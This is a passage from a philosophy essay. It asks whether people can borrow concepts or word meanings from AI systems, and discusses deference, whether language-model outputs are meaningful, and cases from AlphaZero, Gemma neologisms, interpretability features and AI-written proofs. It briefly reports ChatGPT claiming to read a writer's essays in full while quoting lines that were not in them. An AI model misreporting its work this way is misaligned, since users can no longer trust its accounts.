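But the example becomes less convincing if Alfred keeps his word. Suppose the neighbour tells him, "That isn't Alpha you can hear. Alpha is the baby, and she sleeps all night. It's the dog." An ordinary person would reply that he had been wrong about Alpha. If Alfred says this too, he has let his neighbour correct his use of the name, which is a modest form of deferring. If he rejects this and every similar correction, and goes on using "Alpha" for whatever is making the noise, it is no longer clear that he is talking about the baby, and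 he is starting to resemble the owner of the aardvark.

Thuns treats this willingness to accept correction as the main evidence that people defer over meaning. Someone who confuses the two vegetables may say there are courgettes in the fridge when there are only cucumbers. If she learns which is which, she will agree that what she said was false rather than claim it was true in her own sense of "courgette".

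However, other people would say she had spoken falsely even if she refused to agree. Thuns notes that people hold speakers to the public meanings of their words, whatever the speakers had in mind. This helps Cappelen and Deutsch, because it suggests that a stubborn person can mean what everyone else means without cooperating.

The best defence of deference is therefore to require it of a community but not of every member. A word can have a stable meaning despite a few speakers like Alfred, as long as most speakers are willing to be corrected. If everyone were like Alfred, it would be hard to see what would keep them using a word in the same way.

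Cappelen and Dever say something close to this in the chapter on alien content. They think that externalism is true of English partly because English speakers are disposed to defer when experts correct them, and that the arguments for externalism would fail if speakers declined to defer. They allow in a note that this behaviour might only be evidence for externalism, rather than what makes it true. Their view is compatible with Cappelen and Deutsch's if the chapter is about whole communities and the anarchist is an exception within one.

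This defence matters more for new words than for old ones. Alfred can be a free rider because the name "Alpha" was already in use when he heard it. The first people to say "gloobish" have no established practice to rely on, so they must connect the word with the system's category themselves. An obvious way is to treat the system's output as a correction of their own guesses. This requires them to give way to the system, but not to respect it or think that it knows anything. So the best version of the requirement does make deference necessary for "gloobish", but the original doubt doesn't threaten this kind of deference.

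### Borrowing from an alien language

Cappelen and Dever's second worry is that deference might be the wrong relation for passing meanings between humans and machines. They suggest that an alien kind of deference might be needed, or that the alien language might be "entirely deference-proof".

This would be a serious problem for people who wanted to speak the AI's language, but it is much less serious for people who want to add a word to English. English took "kangaroo" from Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language in which the original word names one kind of kangaroo. English speakers now use it for many kinds. The English word got its meaning from how English speakers used it, whatever rules gave the original word its meaning. This example suggests that we can borrow a word even if the rules behind it are alien to us, but that the word may not keep its old meaning.

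People might be able to borrow contents even from a deference-proof language. Suppose a woman uses a private symbol in her diary for whatever mood she is in when she draws it. Her sister can't use the symbol with that meaning, however much she defers, because it has that meaning only when the diarist draws it. But if the sister found out which mood the diarist was in last Tuesday, she could invent an English word for that mood.

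English speakers developed their habits of accepting correction among humans, and perhaps those habits don't yet extend to machines. But Cappelen and Dever insist that what gives words their meanings is contingent and depends partly on how a community behaves. If so, epidemiologists who consistently let the system correct them might make deference to it part of what gives their words meaning.

People who want to speak the AI's own language would need one of the other routes Cappelen and Dever mention, either causal interaction with the AI or a shared convention. Cappelen and Deutsch favour causal explanations for human languages. They quote Timothy Williamson's view that the events in the history of a word, like those in the history of a tree, belong together because they are causally connected, not because they have something in common. In *Semantic deference versus semantic coordination*,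 Schroeter and Schroeter (2016) also use causal and historical links, but not deference, as part of their explanation of how meaning depends on other people.

It is hard to say which interactions count. A cleaner who dusts the red light every night for twenty years has interacted with the system often, but hasn't learned to speak its language. Cappelen and Deutsch think it is a mistake to expect a neat list of conditions. Their view is reasonable for describing English, which exists whether or not philosophers can explain it, but it is less helpful to people who are trying to create a shared meaning and need to know what to do.

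The other route is convention. On David Lewis's account, a convention is roughly a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the left is a standard example. The data-mining system would flash its light even if no one were there to see it, and it doesn't seem to expect anything of anyone, so it probably can't be a party to a convention of truthfulness and trust.

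That rules out speaking the system's language on Lewis's account, but it doesn't rule out using "gloobish". Sailors have conventions about what the flashes of a lighthouse mean, though an automatic lighthouse takes no part in them. Epidemiologists could likewise have a convention of truthfulness and trust among themselves, without the system taking part. They would try to call something gloobish only if it had the factor that the light detects, and they would believe one another when they called something gloobish.

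### When everyone defers to everyone else

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a proposal that language models defer to human speakers simply by adjusting their use of words to the patterns of human usage in their training data. If people also defer to models about what the same words mean, each side is leaving the other to settle the meaning.

People are picking up language from AI models. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also cite a preprint which found that words typical of these models have become more common in people's unscripted speech since ChatGPT was released. They acknowledge that these findings don't show that any word has changed its meaning. They add that the loop between people and models can run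 without anyone retraining a model, since people who pick up a phrase from a chatbot can pass it on to one another.

Recanati's Groundedness Thesis explains why a circle of deference might be a problem. He holds that someone at the end of a chain of deference must use the word without deferring to anybody. Otherwise, nothing fixes what the word means. Woodfield gives the example of a religious sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". The members rely on their guru for the meaning of this phrase, but the guru doesn't understand it either. On Recanati's view, their belief has no definite content, so it is neither true nor false.

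*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives an everyday example of the same dependence. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window. She doesn't know whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, but she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck there. The meaning of her report depends on what the original speaker meant. If a parrot had produced the sentence, her report might have no meaning to inherit.

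Most loops between people and models are less worrying than the sect, because people used the words first. "Arthritis" had a meaning long before any model learned to use it, so someone who now learns the word from a chatbot may be getting it indirectly from human medicine. This assumes that the chatbot doesn't break the chain, which some philosophers doubt. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that Kripke's condition would require the model to have an intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication. Even if they are right, most people who ask a chatbot about arthritis already learned the word from someone else.

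A word that a model coined would be at greater risk of having no fixed meaning. Suppose a chatbot describes a soil sample as "velmic", although nothing about soil led it to choose that word over any other. Readers assume that it is a technical term and begin to use it in articles. A later model learns the word from those articles and explains it by repeating them. Everyone now defers to someone else, so "velmic" might mean no more than "alpha-enlightened" does.

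Woodfield denies that deference always has to stop somewhere. As Thuns explains, scientists studying a disease together may defer to one another for different reasons. A clinician may defer to a pathologist about what the disease does to tissue, while the pathologist defers to the clinician about the symptoms. Neither is the final authority on the disease, but their word for it still has meaning. Recanati replies that these scientists defer only about the facts, whereas his thesis is about people whose words get their content from someone else. Thuns thinks the thesis can be kept only if speakers defer to an imaginary future community with perfect understanding, and would rather give it up.

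Woodfield's scientists and the sect both defer in a circle, but the scientists also examine patients and tissue. They change how they use the word in response to the disease, whereas nothing that happens to Jesus Christ or John Lennon would make the sect's members revise their use of "alpha-enlightened". So a circle of deference may be harmless if some point in it connects the word to the world, even if nobody in the circle is a final authority.

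The data-mining system starts out with such a connection, because its light responds to facts about patients, birds and weather, but it could lose that connection. If doctors start writing "gloobish" in hospital records, and those records go back into the system as data, the light may come to flash mainly at patients already called gloobish. The doctors would then be deferring to a light that was responding to their own use of the word. To prevent this, the researchers could keep the word out of the data and check from time to time whether the things that set off the light are still the ones that shorten people's lives.

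## Whether AI outputs have a meaning to borrow

If "gloobish" means whatever the data-mining system's red light means, it means something only if the light does. If the light means nothing, "gloobish" may have no more meaning than "alpha-enlightened", a phrase that a sect borrowed from a guru who didn't understand it. Cappelen and Dever's doubt about respect and knowledge doesn't address whether the light means anything.

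In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that language models fail to meet it:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable communicative intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal because that was what she had in mind, even though her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean a cricket bat.

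Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" would normally mean that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if Sita can't see far without hers, it may well mean that Sita was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can settle who "she" refers to, so if a chatbot without intentions produced the second sentence, "she" wouldn't refer to either woman in particular.

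They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. So they think an intention is always necessary to settle which conventions apply. This step is less convincing than the examples. They accept that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, since she has no reason to expect them to understand. So the setting helps settle which conventions apply, and a chatbot's conversation with a Canadian has a setting too.

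Small children talk meaningfully without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions. Sita has a separate concept for each meaning of "bat". If the belief that leads her to speak contains her concept of the animal, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, even if she couldn't explain this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions, mainly because of how the models process text.

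### One vector for two kinds of bat

A language model splits text into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't determine what the model's word means. They say the same about whole sentences, including the one about the glasses.

This is true only of the input. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains, each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces a word's vector with one that takes account of the surrounding words. Roughly,

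new vector for "bat" = *a*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub>,

where each *v* comes from the vector of a word in the context, and the *a*'s are weights that add up to 1. The weights depend on how well the vectors match, and training adjusts what counts as a match. In a text about caves, words like "wings" can contribute to the new vector, while in a report of a cricket match "wicket" can. After many layers, the two vectors for "bat" may be very different.

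(A model that generates text can use only the words so far. If "A bat" were the very first words, nothing could yet show which kind it was. But a chatbot usually has a question to go on.)

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, somebody asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. But the question came first, so the internal state that produced "bat" depended on words about mammals and flying. Pronouns are also less of a problem, because researchers have found that the vectors of an older model, BERT, contain information about which expressions refer to the same thing.

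Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that tokens are often fragments like "ee", which aren't units of meaning. But single letters aren't units of meaning either, and people still read words made of them. BERT's vectors contain information about parts of speech and phrase structure, so models seem able to recover much of what the tokens leave out.

Even so, distinguishing two uses of the word "bat" doesn't amount to talking about bats. A librarian who knows no Hungarian might learn to sort Hungarian pages into two piles by which words appear near a certain word, without having any idea what the pages are about. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* describes a hypothetical model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model could become very good at predicting the next word, but its words wouldn't be about anything.

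Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar example. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If people had spoken English* and written exactly the same texts, training would have produced the same model. They use this example against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model's outputs to photocopies, which get their meaning from the original. Lederman and Mahowald think models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but the example suggests that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that correlate with intelligibility.

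But it doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless, because externalists believe something similar about people. Burge's patient could have had the same body and life in a community where "arthritis" meant something else, and externalists don't conclude from this that the word means nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also weaken the second premise by requiring so little of children. They describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a model has different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these affect what it writes next, it has something with that structure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to reply that the states don't represent bats of either kind, which leads back to the dispute about whether models have beliefs about anything except tokens.

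### Words with a history

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, but it would be bizarre to say the message meant nothing.

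This is a good counterexample to the claim that a message can mean only what its sender wanted to tell the recipient. It is weaker against the claim that meaning requires *some* intention, because the doctor did intend to write an English sentence to somebody.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to be meaningful. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines that weren't in them. People want to call this reply false, but a meaningless string can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that the reply is false on its most natural interpretation, which is a clumsy complaint but not an absurd one.

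Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a positive account of where the meaning of AI outputs might come from. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. They also imagine Luke, who sends a friend the same sentence. He read it in a one-sentence article and had never heard of Peano before. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

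Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel, so that belief can't be what makes the name "Peano" refer to Peano when Luke uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen think it refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. Language models learn the name from texts with the same history, so perhaps it refers to him when they use it too.

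They don't claim to have proved this. They allow that speakers may need a minimal intention to use words as their community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one. Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example shows that someone can refer to things without seeing or touching them. But Izzy wants to get out, so it doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could do the same.

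In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag objects that a word's history can't explain its reference on its own. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but isn't H<sub>2</sub>O. The history of our word includes H<sub>2</sub>O but not that liquid, which explains why our word refers only to H<sub>2</sub>O. But wherever there was H<sub>2</sub>O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to oxygen.

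Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H<sub>2</sub>O. But even chemists use the word loosely when they want a drink or need a warm bath for an experiment. Something would then have to determine which of these uses other people defer to, and it is hard to see how history alone could.

This gap in the theory may matter less for language models than it seems to. Whatever made "water" refer to H<sub>2</sub>O did so long before anyone trained a model. A model would only have to inherit that reference, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. Kripke holds that it takes an intention, whereas Cappelen and Deutsch deny that it requires any kind of deference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if Cappelen and Deutsch are right, or if models can have the necessary intentions, but he doubts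 that either condition holds.

If models do inherit meanings in this way, a chatbot's word "arthritis" means arthritis. This doesn't help anyone borrow an alien meaning, because humans already have any meaning that comes from human usage. It also counts against Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that an AI could use our words to express contents of its own. If a credit-scoring system's phrase "high risk" inherits its meaning from English, it just means high risk. Nobody used the flashes of the red light to talk about anything before the researchers built the system, so the flashes have no earlier meaning to inherit.

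### Where the information came from

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever proposed a theory that might apply to the light. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. For example, if most of the information that a model associates with "Peano" comes ultimately from Peano, then the model's word "Peano" refers to him, even if much of the information is wrong.

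The principle is about objects, but something similar could apply to properties. Suppose a single factor has left traces in the hospital records and the weather data, and these traces make the light flash. Then perhaps the light stands for that factor, even if no human language has a word for it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. The information associated with it may have no dominant source, or the dominant source may be the famous boxer. In the second case, the theory would imply that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score was talking about the boxer. Later layers help here as well, because they can separate the boxer from the bank's customer. But the customer may not appear in the training data, so the theory would also have to count information from the conversation.

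Their deeper objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. A puddle, for example, doesn't represent the rain that left it. Cappelen and Dever recognise a similar danger. They imagine Alex, who points to where the quartz crystals are in a pet rock and insists that the rock is saying that it's snowing. When challenged, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings in a different way from people. That reply is unconvincing because not just any fact about a thing can give it a meaning.

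Unlike the rock, the light can be wrong. Some philosophers explain such mistakes by a system's function. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* gives the example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. The frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because it evolved to catch flies. Similarly, the researchers built the data-mining system to find what was shortening people's lives, so a flash at a healthy robin is a mistake. The same article expresses doubt that learning to predict the next word gives a chatbot a function directed at the world. The data-mining system seems more likely to have such a function, because its task was about the world from the beginning. So the light might have a meaning even if a chatbot's sentences don't.

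But a meaning that comes from the builders' purposes may not be very alien. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a thermostat displays a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it to. If the light gets its meaning in the same way, a flash may mean only "This carries whatever is shortening people's lives". The researchers could have said that before they built the system, although they couldn't tell which things it was true of.

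### Pretending that there is a meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from chatbots, even if chatbots' words mean nothing, because readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretence. If an ant's trail happened to spell "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader would automatically think of either the animal or the sports bat, while still agreeing that the trail itself meant nothing. Someone who has asked a chatbot about flying mammals similarly pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer. They take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant to the question and likely to teach them anything.

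Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, bases a similar view on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children pretend that the floor is lava, a real carpet is their prop, and its edges determine where they should imagine the lava. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is a prop in a game in which a fictional character is speaking. People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn where the town of Crotone is by being told it's on the arch.

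Mallory thinks pocket calculators work this way. The marks on the display are meaningless, but people treat them as answers to questions. People can rely on these answers because the marks match the ones they would write if they did the sum correctly by hand.

People who ask their phones when a film starts don't seem to be pretending. Mallory argues that they must be either pretending or deluded, and that pretending is more plausible. But this assumes that the phone's words are meaningless. If the words do have meaning, people may be right to take them literally.

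Pretence is enough for learning facts in familiar terms, but it can't supply an alien meaning. Sita can read either kind of bat into the ant's trail because she already has both concepts. An epidemiologist could pretend that the red light was a colleague telling her something, but she couldn't fill in what, because she has no concept of the factor. So if AI outputs have only ersatz meanings, people can't integrate an alien content by borrowing it from them.

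Mallory points out that a parrot's brain may represent things even if the bird's speech is meaningless, and that the same could be true of a language model. People would then have to get any content from the model's internal states instead of its words.

### Naming what the light detects

People could have a useful word for whatever causes a light, even if the light itself means nothing. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a coated screen glowed when he ran a current through a covered tube nearby. The glow wasn't a message in any language, and he didn't know what was causing it. He called the cause X-rays, and physicists still use the word for those rays.

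Epidemiologists could introduce "gloobish" in the same way, as a name for the property that makes the light flash. The word would then have the meaning Cappelen and Dever wanted, but people would have given it that meaning themselves instead of borrowing it. The light would have to be reliable, but its flashes wouldn't have to mean anything, and the doubt about respect and knowledge wouldn't arise.

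Ostertag's question about water and oxygen comes up again here. The light may respond equally well to the factor, to one ingredient of it, and to something harmless that always accompanies it. But the epidemiologists, unlike the light, certainly have intentions, so they can decide that "gloobish" will apply to whichever of these is shortening lives, and then do experiments to find out which it is. If two unrelated things turn out to be responsible, they can introduce a second word.

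Even if the light has a meaning, a word that people introduce in this way might not match it. For example, the system's category could include a form of the factor that never harms anyone. People would have to call that form gloobish too if they had borrowed the system's meaning, but not if they had only wanted a name for what was killing them.

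## Concepts that people have taken from machines

Epidemiologists could use the word "gloobish" for years and still have to check the red light for every patient. People in chess, interpretability research and mathematics have tried to learn more than this from real systems. Some learned a concept from examples or explanations, while others got little more than a name for it.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

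AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's internal activity nevertheless predicts many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans lack.

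They represented a concept as a vector *v* that can be compared with the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's network. To find one, they took a chess position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered. If *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activity after *t* moves of a weaker one, they required that

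*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t*.

Each side of the inequality is a number that measures how strongly the concept is present, so the preferred line must score at least as high as the other at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet this condition, and the method favours those made up mostly of zeros.

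Some of the vectors applied to only one position, and others represented things that players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help a weaker player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished version about positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. Keeping only concepts that an earlier version hadn't learned removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games could explain them too well.

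Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never showed them names for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

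| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The extra move is worthwhile because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, usually a terrible trade, and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterward.

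These results are encouraging, but four players are very few. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. (Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If the 13 concepts are treated as independent, these figures imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.)

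The study also had no control group of grandmasters. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier versions of AlphaZero, they trained some on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, and those improved much less. Without a similar comparison for people, the grandmasters may have learned only that slow, surprising moves tended to be right in this experiment. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that top players look for surprising moves anyway.

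If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them mostly from examples and not at all from names. AlphaZero's continuations also provided some explanation, because a grandmaster can play through the moves and see why the pawn on h6 matters. But nobody gave the players a general description, and even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

In the final test, the players had nobody to defer to and had to find the moves themselves. They didn't always trust their own ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions players who thought of AlphaZero's move but chose another. It is also unclear whether the players acquired AlphaZero's own concept. A player who solved two of the four puzzles might have a different concept that leads to some of the same moves, which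 would be bridging rather than integration.

### New words for a language model

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that humans and machines classify things differently and need new words for each other's concepts. They propose adding a word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the vector that represents it, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

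Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, they took questions such as "How do I get promoted?" and added a request for that kind of answer, using the new word. They paired each question with a very short answer and one of Gemma's usual, much longer answers. Training then adjusted the new word's vector to make the short answers more likely and the usual ones less likely.

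Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples averaged 1.2. The trained word closed 98 percent of that gap on new questions. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for six other concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers. Across all seven concepts, the words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between normal answers and the examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

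Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the words meant. It had never seen a definition of the word for wrong answers, but it described such answers as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test Gemma's definitions, they put each one into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Longer descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 25 percent for the synonyms Gemma gave most often.

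When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". An English speaker asked for "a lack answer" would not know what to do. But Gemma's answers to such requests averaged 15.8 sentences instead of 42.9, and the median answer from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, and it shows that a definition can be right for machines but useless to people.

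In most of these experiments, the machine borrowed a concept that people already had, such as a single-sentence answer. For two of the words, people borrowed the concept from the machine.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a version of the word "good" to favour the highest-rated answers over the lowest-rated. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, they got an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused to give one. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. People could learn from this that Gemma gives rich language high ratings and refusals low ones. The new word produced the examples, but readers learn from the researchers' description of them in ordinary English. Since the ratings differ by only 0.6,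 that description may leave out a lot of what affects Gemma's ratings.

The other word, "likely", stood for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such an answer 67 percent of the time when a prompt contained the word, and 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. But a person who asks for a likely answer may be unable to recognise one without running Gemini.

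This complicates Cappelen and Dever's complaint that a word like "iliadic" gives its speaker nothing new to do. "Likely" gives its speaker just as little access to its content, but it also gets them answers they might have no other way to request. A word can therefore help people control a machine without helping them think as the machine does.

### Feature 4,217

Interpretability researchers often use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is initially identified only by a number. To label it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common, or get a language model to do this. They can check whether the label predicts which new passages will activate the feature. They can also strengthen or suppress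 the feature and see how the model's output changes.

Suppose feature 4,217 is active at the final whistle in football reports, the last step of recipes and the punchlines of jokes. Until somebody finds the pattern, "feature 4,217" means whatever activates that feature in that model. This is semantic deference, because the model is part of what the label means. If its developer retrains the model, the same number may stand for something else.

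Suppose a researcher guesses that the feature marks the arrival of something people have been waiting for. She hides the model's activity, reads 200 new passages and predicts where the feature will be active. If she is nearly always right, including about a delayed train pulling into a station, she can apply the idea without the model's help. She could use it to discuss a film the model has never processed, and could sensibly say that the film would have had this quality even if nobody had built the model.

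She could also decide, before she understood the pattern, that "feature 4,217" named the property itself, just as Röntgen named X-rays. The label's meaning would then no longer involve the model. But she would still need the model to check every passage, so the decision wouldn't help her think with the concept.

A familiar label can mislead in a different way. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people came to call it the "sentiment neuron", which is a case of bridging. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new word, because the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has discovered.

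The overlap may also be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65 percent.

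### The code in the Unique Games proof

Mathematical proofs are a promising place to look for borrowed concepts, because a proof has to spell out its reasoning. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, you give each point in a network one of *k* colours, and each link has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. The conjecture implies, for example, that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules from games in which no colouring obeys 1 percent.

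Proofs in this area often encode a colour as a table of answers, so that a checker can test the table by reading only a few entries. The "long code" lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour, which takes 2<sup>k</sup> entries for k possible colours. A noise test compares the answers to a question and a slightly altered version of it. The two answers usually match if the table encodes a single colour, and the test tends to catch tables that don't.

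In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that this code was neither the long code nor the short code that specialists already knew. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. She asked Astra for a reasonable statement of what the noise test guaranteed, and it put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

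By the end of October the construction had a name. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls it a "latent alphabet gadget" and provisionally classifies it as new. Xie's description, based on an AI's reading of the proof, is roughly that the gadget decodes a colour from a point in a much larger hidden space. Adding noise to the point rarely changes the colour, but every sufficiently rich family of linear functions detects the noise. The proof can therefore use an existing theorem unchanged.

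A specialist could use that description as a starting point, but a name, a summary and citations don't show that mathematicians have taken up the idea. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) cites OpenAI's theorem, but anyone can build on a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians don't seem to have published any other proofs that use the new code. This is weak evidence that the code is hard to learn, since only two months have passed. Mathematicians may also turn out not to need it. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on the "half space code", which she considers natural.

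### Ideas that people have reused

There are better examples of reuse elsewhere in the same release. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves that certain circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates must be very large. Xie reports taking a lemma from it and combining it with established techniques to cover any fixed number of layers. For *D* layers, where *D* is at least 3, and sufficiently long inputs of length *n*, the number of gates is at least

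2<sup>*cm*</sup>, where *m* = (*n* log *n* / log log *n*)<sup>1/(*D*−1)</sup>

and *c* is a positive constant that depends on *D*. Here an explanation did the work. The lemma states exactly what it assumes and what follows, so a mathematician who has checked its proof can use it without knowing that an AI wrote it.

An earlier case concerns Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the model's argument as innovative and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that people took up a machine's ideas, because it is hard to improve an argument without understanding at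 least part of it.

Something similar may have happened with the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites the AI preprints and a November paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which gives what they call an elementary refutation. A simpler proof would make the result easier to understand, but it might do so by avoiding the ideas in the AI proofs.

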